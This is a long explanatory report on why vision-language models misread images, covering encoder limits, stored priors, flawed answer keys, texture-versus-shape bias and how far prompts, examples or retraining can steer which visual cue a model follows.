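# Correcting Machine Vision: Training Data, Prompts, Evaluation and the Choice of a Human Standard

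## What it means for a machine to misread an image

A vision-language model is a program that takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and produces a text answer. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and forms, and get a first opinion on medical scans. In this report, "misreading" means giving an answer about an image that departs from the standard chosen for it, such as the facts of the scene or an expert's judgement, whatever the cause. People easily confuse two parts of any claim that a machine has misread an image: what happened between the image and the answer, and someone's decision about which answer was right.

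The usual example of a misread image is a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels that Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, gave to three photographs of cows. Clarifai labelled the cow in a pasture "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The labels for a third cow, also by the sea, included "mammal" but not "cow".

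The likely explanation is that most photographs of cows also show grass, so grass became a cue for "cow" during training (a cue is any property of an image that can support an answer). Three photographs are weak evidence, but Beery and colleagues also tested a classifier on pictures from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. It mislabelled 19% of animal pictures from the locations it had trained on and 41% of those from new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. So the background probably doesn't explain all of the increase. Lighting, camera and viewpoint also change with location.

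These systems are image classifiers without language. Each has a fixed list of labels, computes a score for each label and returns the one with the highest score. Nobody can ask it a question or tell it what the picture is for, so people can change only its training and its scoring. A vision-language model also takes a question, which people can reword to correct an answer but which can also introduce errors.

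### One photograph, from training to score

Give the beach photograph to a vision-language model with the question "What animal is this?", and suppose that the answer is "A dog."

A model's answer about an image starts with its training data, mostly images paired with text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the text better. In the process, the weights come to store a lot of information about how things usually are, such as cows standing on grass and dogs running on beaches. Many papers call this stored knowledge the model's "prior".

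Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides the typical model into a vision encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers, a language model, which produces the text, and a connector between them. The encoder first cuts the image into square patches. In Google's Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), an image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes a grid of 64 × 64 patches, and the encoder computes a list of numbers for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighbours then shrinks the grid to 16 × 16. The language model receives the picture as the remaining 256 lists, called visual tokens. Each token stands for an area of roughly 56 × 56 pixels, which might contain the whole of a cow far down the beach.

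The language model receives these tokens together with the prompt, meaning the text, and any further images, that someone supplies with the request. It writes its answer one text token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With *v* for the visual tokens and *q* for the question, the probability of an answer is

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, q) = p(t₁ | v, q) × p(t₂ | t₁, v, q) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v, q).

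The picture appears in every factor, but the formula doesn't determine how much it affects the prediction, and the effect can be very small. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained small models that have no separate encoder and feed the patches almost directly to the language model. On images of documents, the prediction error of one such model, measured in nats, fell from 2.35 to 1.52 during training. Replacing the document with a plain grey image never raised the error by more than 0.11 nats, so nearly all of the improvement came from learning the language. Larger public models of this design, such as Gemma 4 12B, use the image far more, and so did the small model once it was given a pretrained encoder.

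Finally, an evaluator, often a program, scores the answer by comparing it with an answer key, the set of labels that counts as correct. "Dog" does not match "cow", so the evaluator records a miss, but not the reason for it.

### Three causes of a wrong answer

A model may misread an image because the information never got through its encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for pairs of images that look plainly different to people but nearly the same to CLIP, the encoder in many models of the time. Each pair had to have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP, where 1 means that the lists of numbers representing the two images point in exactly the same direction, and below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. The resulting test had 300 easy questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.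 A model earned credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, and every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Still, a similarity of 0.95 leaves a small difference that a later stage could in principle detect.

The encoder may instead have registered the cow, and the answer came from somewhere else. To check for this, researchers use a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on a model's internal numbers to test whether those numbers contain a piece of information. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of the image that each question was about. On 83 images, linear probes on the encoders of six models distinguished blurred from sharp with an accuracy of 72% to 79%, while the models' most probable next word changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang had picked those images because blurring hardly changed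 one model's output, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Detecting a blur in the encoder also doesn't show that the encoder holds the answer to the question.

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used counterfactual images, which are altered to contradict common knowledge, such as an ostrich with three legs. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave the right count for 138 ordinary pictures, then repeated that count for the altered copy in 131 cases. When the final answer followed stored knowledge, a probe slightly more complex than a linear one could still read the true count partway through the language model about half the time. The other half of these cases may well belong with the first cause.

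One task shows both causes at work. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to copy out a grid of coloured squares as numbers. With three colours, where guessing gets a third of the squares right, Qwen3-VL-8B fell to 35% on a 12 × 12 grid, although a probe on its encoder read a 32 × 32 grid without error. At 64 × 64 the probe fell to 55%, which suggests that the encoder was losing detail. However, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) points out that a failed probe shows only that this probe could not recover the information. Researchers can therefore demonstrate that a model encoded information but did not use it, while the claim that it never encoded the information is usually just the best remaining guess.

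The model may also have made no mistake. If the question was "What is this?", "a beach" is a reasonable reply to the cow photograph. *IRIS* (2026) reports on people who asked models questions that could refer to more than one thing in a picture. In the failed trials it analyzed where the model received only the image and an ambiguous question, 70% of the responses wrongly assumed which object the person meant.

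The answer key can also be wrong. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked the labels in POPE, a popular test of whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture. Of the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% were mislabeled and another 13.8% were ambiguous, for example because a teddy bear may or may not count as a bear. With the corrected key, the model that had ranked first on average among 17 models dropped to tenth.

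*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes for questions that need outside knowledge, such as which country a palace stands in. The researchers first check that the model recognises the palace, by requiring it to accept the correct name and reject three decoys. If the model passes but still answers wrongly, they add the name to the question and ask again. A correct answer then means that the model had stored the fact but did not retrieve it from the picture. Small classifiers trained on these results predicted the type of failure before the model answered, and sending each question to the matching remedy raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. However, some of the remedies supply missing information outright, and the researchers produced the poor-quality images by degrading good ones.

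### Four places to intervene

Developers can change the training data by adding photographs of cows on beaches, correcting labels, or reweighting, which makes some examples count for more so that relying on a misleading pattern no longer helps the model. These fixes require access to the original training data and the means to retrain the model, and for most commercial models only the company has either. To give a sense of the scale, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training the part that connects the vision encoder to the language model on about 67 billion tokens, then the whole model on about a trillion, then on about another trillion with longer inputs. The cost of labelling depends on the flaw, but somebody has to know which images carry the misleading pattern.

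Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It requires the model's weights, or a provider that offers the service, and far less computing than training from scratch. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) show how many labelled examples it can take to overcome a bias from earlier training. They fine-tuned an image classifier that had learned to tell men from women so that it would detect other attributes in photographs of faces. With few examples, the old association with gender affected the new task. It stopped mattering after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

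Fine-tuning is a data remedy in the sense that its effect depends on the choice of new examples. Wang and Russakovsky, for instance, nearly halved the bias in one case by raising a correlation with gender in the fine-tuning set from 20% to 30%. But fine-tuning only adjusts weights that the original collection has already shaped. The collection itself stays the same, so anyone who trains a new model on it will meet the same flaw again. In their survey *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) list the loss of earlier knowledge among the risks of fine-tuning.

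**Prompt.** Anyone who can use a model can reword a question with almost no effort. A user can also add worked examples to the prompt, called in-context examples, which leave the model's weights unchanged. This takes only a handful of labelled images, but they lengthen every request and affect only that request. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that 16 examples raised accuracy on counterfactual images by 27.2% in a model with 235 billion parameters (weights) and by 15.1% in one with 32 billion. Models with 4 and 8 billion gained less, and they seem to have learned mainly the format of the answers. Rewording alone can have little effect. When Zhou and colleagues changed "How many legs does this animal have?" to "Count the legs of this animal", their small model still gave the animal's usual number of legs for 120 of 132 altered pictures.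 Fine-tuning a model of the same type on altered pictures raised its score from 11.6% to 65.2% on the subset they analysed.

**Evaluation.** Changing the answer key or the scoring rule requires only the model's answers and almost no computing, but it takes human attention. In Neuhaus and Hein's work, two people had to agree on labels for 500 images. This approach leaves the model unchanged, which is appropriate if it read the images correctly but doesn't fix any real misreading.

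### Whose reading counts

None of these remedies determines what the corrected answer should be. Four possible standards come up often: the facts of the scene, what most people would report, an expert's judgement, and the purpose of the person asking.

These standards agree for many pictures, but not for the cow on the beach. By the facts of the scene, Clarifai's five labels were arguably all true, since there was water, a beach and no person. Most people would say "a cow", and by that standard the service missed the main thing in the picture. A cattle breeder might name the breed, or object that the animal is a bullock, not a cow. For a lifeguard searching aerial photographs for swimmers, "no person" is the only label that matters.

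Psychologists have studied since the 1970s how ordinary people and experts differ in naming things. Most people call a dog a "dog" rather than an "animal" or its breed, while specialists tend to use the narrower name. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (*Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, 2025) looked for the same habit in two models. Llama 3.2 used the everyday word for 60% of 28,250 images, and for 54% when the prompt told it to answer as an expert. Molmo's share fell from 52% to 49%. The shifts are small, and the figures do not show whether the other words were narrower or broader. But they suggest that a prompt can move a model from one standard towards another, in which case some of its answers will be wrong by a fixed answer key.

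Some people who work on misreadings want to correct the training. They argue that if stored knowledge overrides the picture, the fault is in the weights, and it is unreasonable to expect millions of users to work around it in their prompts. Retraining costs money, and it applies a single choice of standard to everybody. Others prefer to improve the prompts. They argue that much of the information is already inside the model, that the user, unlike the developer, knows the purpose of the question, and that a prompt is easy to undo. Prompting works less well for small models, and it depends on the user suspecting that the first answer was wrong.

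The third response is to measure better before changing anything, since some of the gap between people and machines comes from errors in the answer key. Better measurement does not always favour the machine. Zhou and colleagues found that a model can agree with the key, and with most people, on a picture that no longer shows anything. They put the corrected POPE questions to models while blurring the pictures step by step until no outline was recognisable. About half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of those were correct.

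## Texture against shape in object recognition

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so the answer "cat" does not show which of the two a model used. To separate them, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combine the outline of one thing with the surface of another. The best-known picture has a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* mentions a bear made of aluminium cans and an airplane made of clock faces.

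In a cue-conflict image, an object's shape suggests one answer and its texture another. People nearly always judge by shape, while the image classifiers of the 2010s mostly relied on texture. Researchers have since tried to change this bias through both retraining and prompting.

### Measuring the bias

Geirhos and colleagues started from 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 everyday categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. A style-transfer program, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, combined them into 1,280 pictures. The researchers used only source pictures that all four classifiers in the test had labelled correctly. This ruled out the possibility that a classifier answered "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin because it couldn't recognise the cat in the original photograph.

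The measure is a simple ratio:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a model classifies 100 cue-conflict images, and its answers match the shape in 60, the texture in 20 and neither in the other 20. Its shape bias is 60 / (60 + 20) = 75%. A second model's answers match the shape in 30 images, the texture in 10 and neither in 60. Its shape bias is 30 / (30 + 10), also 75%, although it recognised half as many shapes. Shape bias is the proportion of shape answers among those that match either cue, so it doesn't measure how often the model recognises shape or texture.

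For this reason, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, also report the share of answers that match either the shape or the texture, which would be 80% for the first model and 40% for the second. They point out that a model could reach a perfect shape bias just by mislabelling every picture it would otherwise have labelled by texture.

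In the 2018 experiment, ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there were no right or wrong answers. Their shape bias was 95.9%. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, it was 22.1%. The other three classifiers scored 17.2%, 31.2% and 42.9%. When ResNet-50 received the cat in elephant skin, its first answer was "Indian elephant", and none of its top three labels was a cat. (The third was "black swan".)

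All four networks date from 2012 to 2015, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. They were trained on ImageNet, more than a million photographs labelled with 1,000 categories. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar texture bias in deeper, wider and more compact networks, and in one trained on a different collection of photographs.

### Repainting the training images

The researchers suspected that the training pictures made texture too useful. A small patch of fur or metal is often enough to identify an object, so a network can score well without learning what the whole object looks like. They tested this with a BagNet, a network that combines evidence from small patches but can't use their arrangement. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, its five best guesses still included the right label for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs.

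Their remedy was Stylized-ImageNet, a new version of the training set. A program repainted every photograph in ImageNet once, each in the style of a painting picked at random from a set of 79,434. In a photograph of a ring-tailed lemur, for example, brushstrokes replace the fur while the large contours mostly survive, and the label remains "ring-tailed lemur".

Because the choice of painting has nothing to do with the label, two lemurs get different brushstrokes and a teapot may get the same ones as a lemur, so texture no longer predicts the label. Weights that rely on texture now produce errors, and training adjusts them to favour what the repainted lemurs still have in common, which is mostly their shape. The BagNet's results suggest that the repainting worked as intended. After training on the new pictures, its five best guesses included the right label for only 10.0% of them, compared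 with 79.0% for ResNet-50, which can combine information from across the image.

This training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The researchers made the test pictures with a different style-transfer method from the one used in training, so the network had not merely adapted to the quirks of one method. Because the architecture was unchanged, the texture bias was not an unavoidable result of the design, at least for this network.

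The effect on other tasks depended on whether the training data still included ordinary photographs. The table gives three results for ResNet-50 from Geirhos and colleagues: how often its first answer was right on ordinary ImageNet photographs, its score for locating objects in a picture, and its average error over 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur, snow and compression.

| Training images | First answer right | Locating objects | Error on damaged images (lower is better) |
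|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Repainted images | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The network in the second row, which has the 81% shape bias, lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Its 60.2% may overstate how well the method works, since the researchers started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet. Training on both sets and then on photographs again recovered all of the accuracy and made the network better at locating objects, but it lost more than half of the gain on damaged images.

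### Asking for shape or for texture

Gavrikov and colleagues tested how much difference it makes to ask a vision-language model to go by an object's outline. They gave the same cue-conflict images to more than twenty models, including GPT-4V, Google's Gemini Pro Vision and several open models from 2023 and early 2024. Their standard prompt was to choose which of 16 lettered options best described the image.

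With this neutral question, the models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, above ResNet-50's 22% but below the human 96%. Asking for a short caption instead made little difference on average, though some models' scores changed considerably.

Judging by the paper's figures, the rise in shape bias probably comes mostly from the vision encoder rather than the language model. A version of CLIP that many of these models use as their encoder has a shape bias of about 60% on its own. Gavrikov and colleagues compared eleven vision-language models with their encoders. Five had a higher shape bias than the encoder and six had a lower one, with differences that ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points and averaged close to zero. CLIP itself learned from images paired with text, so language may have mattered at that earlier stage.

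The language model seems to affect how each picture is interpreted. Gavrikov and colleagues argue that the encoder passes on both texture and shape cues and that the language model then suppresses one of them.

Researchers first checked whether a vision-language model and its encoder make errors on the same pictures, counting every answer other than the shape as an error. The overlap, corrected for chance, was never above 78.7%, so the two sometimes erred on different pictures. If the visual tokens contained only the encoder's preferred cue, the language model could not recover the other one. The tokens therefore probably contain information about both, at least for some pictures.

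They then looked at the probabilities behind the answers. Each option has a letter, and the model's first text token is that letter, so the token probabilities show how likely the model was to answer "cat" or "elephant". In the three models that allowed this check, nearly all of the probability went to a single option, whereas a model that weighed the two cues might give 60% to one and 40% to the other. The cue that the model didn't choose was often not even the second most likely option. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the top two options were the shape and the texture for only 17.7% of the pictures.

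This is good evidence that the final answer ignores one cue, but weaker evidence about what happens to that cue inside the model. The probabilities come from the model's output, so the ignored cue could still be present in the language model's activations, as the true leg count sometimes was when Zhou and colleagues used altered animal pictures. Linear probes at several stages would test this more directly.

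If the visual tokens contain both shape and texture cues, a prompt might make the model rely more on the cue that usually has less influence. Gavrikov and colleagues first wrote prompts by hand, such as one asking the model to identify the primary shape in the image. Prompts that asked for shape often gave about the same result as the neutral question, while prompts that asked for texture changed the answers more. Synonyms for "shape" and "texture" also had some effect, so the models were not just reacting to those particular words.

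The researchers then automated the search for prompts. A separate language model wrote a prompt, received the resulting shape bias and accuracy, and used them to write the next. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, these prompts moved the shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little change in accuracy. They were better than the handwritten prompts at raising texture answers but only roughly as good at raising shape answers. A related model, whose language model had 34 billion parameters instead of 13 billion, was no easier to steer.

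The range of 23 points is probably somewhat inflated, because the search optimised the prompts on the same images used to measure them. The researchers present the result as proof that such prompts exist. The same method moved InternVL-Chat 1.1 by less than six points when the coarse detail of one photograph conflicted with the fine detail of another blended with it. Tests from 2026 cover seven other conflicts.

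People are hard to steer too. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and click on the texture, the participants' shape bias fell only to about 70%. Telling them to go by shape changed almost nothing, but they were already at 96% and had little room to rise. That explanation doesn't work for a model that starts near 60%. The encoder may have captured the shape too poorly in the remaining pictures for any wording to help, though the experiment doesn't settle this. If it did, only a change to the weights would raise the model's shape bias much further.

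Retraining moved ResNet-50 by 59 points, much more than any prompt achieved, although the comparison is rough because the models and their starting points differ.

### Taking cues away instead

Another way to study shape is to remove the other cues, for example by showing a model only a silhouette and counting how often it names the object. This measures how well the model can recognise objects by shape, not just whether it favours shape over texture. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* summarises several older tests like this. In one, networks labelled silhouettes with about 40% accuracy. In others, they did poorly on glass ornaments that people easily recognised as animals or objects, and could not classify outline drawings at all. The researchers concluded that the networks used short stretches of contour but not the overall arrangement of the parts.

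Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published the largest recent test in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. According to the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz, in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks of very different designs and training methods. Some images were black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur with no visible outline. A third kind filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which preserved the details inside it but removed the large outline.

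No network matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

Some press coverage went further. The summary of Voss's article *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (2026) calls the gap "structural, not fixable", and Südostschweiz describes silhouettes as a hurdle AI often cannot overcome. A news agency report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer objetos* (2026), more modestly says that current models have difficulty with overall shape.

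The study's design supports only the modest version of the claim. Kato, He and colleagues compared finished networks. To show that nobody can close the gap, they would have had to try closing it with new training data, objectives or designs, and fail. Voss's own article lists remedies of these kinds and adds that the study did not measure how much any of them would help. It also attributes to the paper the hypothesis that standard training sets reinforce texture bias. If so, the problem lies at least partly in the data.

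Still, a weakness found in more than 200 networks of varied design is unlikely to be a quirk of one architecture. Stylized-ImageNet is only a partial counterexample. The 81% shows that retraining changed which cue the network relied on, but the network may still have been worse than people at recognizing silhouettes.

*Natural shape features facilitate object representation in cortical area V4* reports that ConvNeXT, a newer network, classified natural shapes much more accurately than artificial control shapes, with gains of 43.5% for local cues and 63.1% for global ones. At least one modern network therefore contains some information about global shape, though its ordinary answers may not depend on it. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether any current architecture perceives whole shapes as people do.

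Removing cues can make an image unfamiliar to a network, a problem Geirhos and colleagues had already noticed with their silhouettes and line drawings. A network trained only on photographs has no experience of solid black shapes on a white page, so it may fail for that reason rather than because it can't use shape. Geirhos and colleagues turned to cue-conflict images partly to avoid this problem. In the *iScience* study, according to Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle*, networks sometimes classified altered images as crossword puzzles. They could have failed to recognize the cat, or "crossword puzzle" could have been a reasonable label for a black-and-white pattern when they had to choose from a fixed list.

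A silhouette also contains only part of an object's shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) notes that inner contours, shading and shadows convey shape too, especially from unusual angles, and that many earlier tests concentrated on the outer contour. A poor score on silhouettes therefore does not show that a system is poor at using shape in general.

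### Is shape the right standard?

The image of a cat with elephant skin is synthetic, so there is no real animal to check a label against. Gavrikov and colleagues concede that, based on the picture alone, either label would be correct. These tests use the answer most people give as the standard, and holding machines to that standard requires a justification that the picture cannot provide.

Systems that rely on shape make different mistakes from those that rely on texture. Perception researchers writing in the newspaper DT Next in 2026 argue that a system relying on shape might confuse a cat with a tiger, but would be unlikely to call it an elephant. They also imagine a self-driving car approaching a vandalised stop sign. A person would still recognise the sign by its shape and surroundings, but a system that relies on surface patterns could mistake it for an advertisement.

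Geirhos and colleagues make a similar argument about robustness. Rain, snow and camera noise easily disturb textures but leave an object's outline fairly stable, so a model that uses shape should recognize objects in degraded images more accurately. In one set of tests, their network with the 81% shape bias did better than the ordinary one on almost every distortion except blur, although it had not been trained on any of them.

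But on the broader test of 15 kinds of damage, that network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, scoring 77.3 against 76.7 (lower is better). It handled noise better but changes in brightness much worse. Training on photographs and repainted images together brought the clear improvement, to 69.3. That gain may have come from greater use of shape or from the greater variety of training pictures. The comparison doesn't include the network needed to tell these apart, one trained on equally varied images that kept its texture bias.

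Texture can also be good evidence of what an object is. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* describes an experiment with 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object. The network's first answer matched the shape for only 5 of them. However, its answers depended more on shape for rigid and man-made objects, and more on texture for animals. This division is fairly reasonable, because manufacturers can cover a chair in almost any material, while leopards have a characteristic coat that stays recognisable when the animal is curled up or half hidden.

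Geirhos and colleagues recommend their method for tasks where knowledge of the field suggests that shape will be more useful than texture. Finding road signs in the snow is plausibly one such task. Identifying a fabric or a type of wood requires texture, so a model with a human-like shape bias would start from the wrong cue.

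## Which conflicts between visual cues a prompt can settle

In the 2025 tests on images of cats with elephant skin, prompts shifted the models' preferences only within a limited range. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) examined whether prompts are similarly limited in seven other conflicts. It measured what people and 15 vision-language models choose by default, then tried to change the models' choices with prompts, in-context examples and a small amount of training.

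### Seven ways to combine photographs

The researchers collected about 20 stock photographs for each of 32 kinds of object, such as clocks, boats and teddy bears. Each test picture combines photographs of two different objects, or three for colour, so each cue supports a different answer.

In one conflict, two photographs appear side by side (left against right). In another, one photograph is above the other (top against bottom). In a third, one photograph partly covers another and casts a shadow (foreground against background). In a fourth, the name of one object runs across a photograph of another, such as the word "boat" over a clock (object against text).

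The colour conflict is less familiar. A digital image stores three brightness values for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. The researchers combined three photographs into one image, using the light-and-dark pattern of one for the red values, another for the green and the third for the blue. The "red" object is therefore the one whose outline appears in the red values, whatever its colour in real life.

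The other two conflicts rely on the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Broad, low-frequency waves carry large areas of light and dark, while narrow, high-frequency waves carry edges and fine detail. In the conflict between coarse and fine detail, the lowest 15% of the frequencies along each axis come from one photograph and the rest from another. One such picture, which combines the coarse form of an hourglass with the fine detail of a truck, looks like a truck from close up and like an hourglass from far away.

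Each wave also has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its light and dark bands fall). The phases determine where waves line up to form edges, while the amplitudes determine only the overall mix of coarse and fine patterns. In the amplitude-phase conflict, an image combines the amplitudes of one photograph with the phases of another.

Every model was asked the neutral question "Which option best describes the image?" and had to reply with the letter of one of 16 options. Each cue's score is calculated like the shape bias, leaving out answers that match no cue in the picture. Users of mobile apps answered the same question through Rapidata, an annotation platform. They gave ten answers for each of 20,160 pictures, using 54,122 accounts, though one person may hold several accounts. The app users chose among eight options instead of 16, but this difference probably matters little,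 because no score moved by more than 3.9 percentage points when the researchers gave one model eight options.

### What people and models choose by default

People had almost no preference between left and right or between top and bottom. Gemma-4-12B chose the left photograph in 72.2% of its answers and the top one in 69.1%, while InternVL3.5-8B chose the bottom one in 65.2%. It's hard to call the models' preferences misreadings, because both objects are equally present and the question allows only one answer.

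The models differed most on overlaid text. People named the object in the photograph 67.5% of the time and the written word otherwise. The smallest Qwen3.5 model named the object in only 29.4% of its answers, and Qwen3.6-27B in 99.0%. In both families that the researchers tested at several sizes, the larger models named the object much more often than the smallest. The largest models beat people here if the standard is what the photograph shows, but if the standard is what people report, they give the majority's answer too often.

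The largest consistent gap between people and models is in how often they follow coarse detail. People did so in 79.5% of their answers, and no model exceeded 61.0%. But this gap depends heavily on the set-up. In a follow-up test, four models chose the fine detail at least 98.7% of the time when the boundary between coarse and fine was 5% of the maximum frequency, and the coarse detail at least 92.7% of the time when it was 30%. The participants also viewed the pictures on mobile devices, and small pictures favour coarse detail just as distant ones do.

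The number of visual tokens matters too. Gemma-4-E4B normally turns one of these pictures into 1,089 tokens. With a limit of 70, each token covers a larger area and averages out the fine detail. With the same weights and prompt, this lower limit raised the model's preference for coarse detail from 42.1% to 80.5%, roughly the human figure.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect from blurring the test images. More blur increased the shape bias of a version of CLIP that started at 60%. A moderate blur also raised the agreement between the model and people on which images they got wrong from 0.28 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means full agreement. Someone who wants the coarse reading can therefore blur the picture instead of changing the prompt, but would lose any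 small print.

As with shape and texture, a model can score near 50% overall and still be nearly certain about each picture. Gavrikov and colleagues also measured how evenly the models divided their probability between the conflicting cues, on a scale from 0 (all on one cue) to 1 (an even split). When coarse and fine detail conflicted, Gemma-4-E4B stayed at or below 0.05, so it strongly favored one cue each time, even though its answers overall divided 42 to 58 between the two.

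### Asking for a particular cue

To give prompts a good chance of working, the researchers had another language model, GPT-6 Luna, write and revise them. The search started from the neutral question and a handwritten one, produced up to 12 further candidates, and kept the prompt that most often led to answers matching the target cue. The search used pictures of 16 kinds of object and the final test used the other 16, so the results are not inflated in the way the 2025 search's probably were.

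The table shows the share of answers that followed each cue. All 15 models received the neutral question, and ten of them also received the optimised prompts.

| Cue | People, neutral question | Models, neutral question | Models, prompt for this cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 51.2% | 42.7–72.2% | 99.7–100% |
| Object | 67.5% | 29.4–99.0% | 90.0–99.8% |
| Text | 32.5% | 1.0–70.6% | 95.0–99.8% |
| Foreground | 59.5% | 51.5–56.5% | 53.1–77.7% |
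| Background | 40.5% | 43.5–48.5% | 53.2–72.0% |
| Coarse detail | 79.5% | 42.1–61.0% | 56.5–69.8% |
| Fine detail | 20.5% | 39.0–57.9% | 47.9–68.9% |
| Green channel | 71.2% | 45.9–60.9% | 46.4–64.0% |
| Blue channel | 8.8% | 10.0–22.4% | 12.9–29.0% |
| Amplitude | 2.6% | 0–1.3% | 0.2–13.0% |

The handwritten question about the left or top half of the image was enough to settle conflicts of position. The prompts for text and object worked nearly as well, even in models that had shown a strong bias toward the other cue.

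Foreground prompts worked better in larger models. The best one reached 53.1% in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, barely above its default, and 74.5% in the 27-billion-parameter model. For colour, the search produced elaborate instructions, such as "trace the shape that the blue values form and ignore the rest", but no score rose by more than nine points.

Prompts for amplitude mostly made the answers worse. Averaged over the models, amplitude answers rose from 0.3% to 2.2% of all answers, while answers that named an object in neither photograph rose from 4.1% to 28.6%. People might do no better, but the human participants saw only the neutral question, so nobody knows how well they could follow an instruction to read the amplitudes or the red channel.

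### Why in-context examples failed

Examples might convey a cue that is hard to put into words. The researchers placed five solved pictures before each test picture, and all five answers followed the target cue. If the target was the bottom photograph, each answer named the bottom object. The question stayed neutral, so the model had to infer the rule from the examples.

Steering a model with examples in the prompt almost never worked. Gemma-4-E4B moved toward the bottom photograph whichever answer the examples gave. Five examples with bottom answers raised its share of bottom answers from 51.1% to 95.4%, and five with top answers lowered its share of top answers from 48.9% to 4.6%.

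To find out why, the researchers asked four models to describe the examples and state the rule behind the answers. With amplitude, the models described only the object that supplied the phases, and often described the given answers as wrong. With foreground, colour and detail, they mostly described all the objects, but they named the right rule in at most 5% of their explanations and otherwise gave rules such as choosing the most prominent object. With text, they named the rule in 74% to 100% of explanations, but followed the written word in only 2.5% to 39.1% of their answers.

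The format may partly explain the last result, because a model could write up to 2,048 tokens when explaining the rule but only one when applying it.

These failures seem to contradict *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, where 16 examples raised accuracy by 9.7 to 30.3 percentage points in five models of roughly 30 billion parameters. The wording of the questions probably explains most of the difference. The questions in those tests already named the property, such as the number of legs, and the examples only had to keep the model from relying on its stored knowledge.

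Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Watch and Learn*, measured how much stating the task in the question improves accuracy. On two tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 78.3% of the time when the question stated the task, and 44.8% when a generic instruction told it only to look at the examples. When it first transcribed the pictures into text, it was almost always right. So it could read the pictures and infer a rule from written examples, but it was much worse at inferring one directly from pictures.

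Training can narrow this gap. Shabtay and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 23,578 sets of examples in which no text reveals the rule, and its average accuracy on 11 tasks rose from 62.3% to 77.4%. Those tasks included reading clocks and inferring arithmetic operations, but not choosing between blended objects. It is also unknown whether examples would help when the prompt already names the cue, because Gavrikov and colleagues tested examples only with the neutral question.

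### Whether the cue reaches the language model

Gavrikov and colleagues attribute the limits of prompting to what the visual tokens contain. A prompt acts on the language model, which can choose only among the cues it receives. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the logic behind this idea in *Position*. If two pictures that need different answers produce the same internal representation, no model can answer both correctly, however much it reasons in text.

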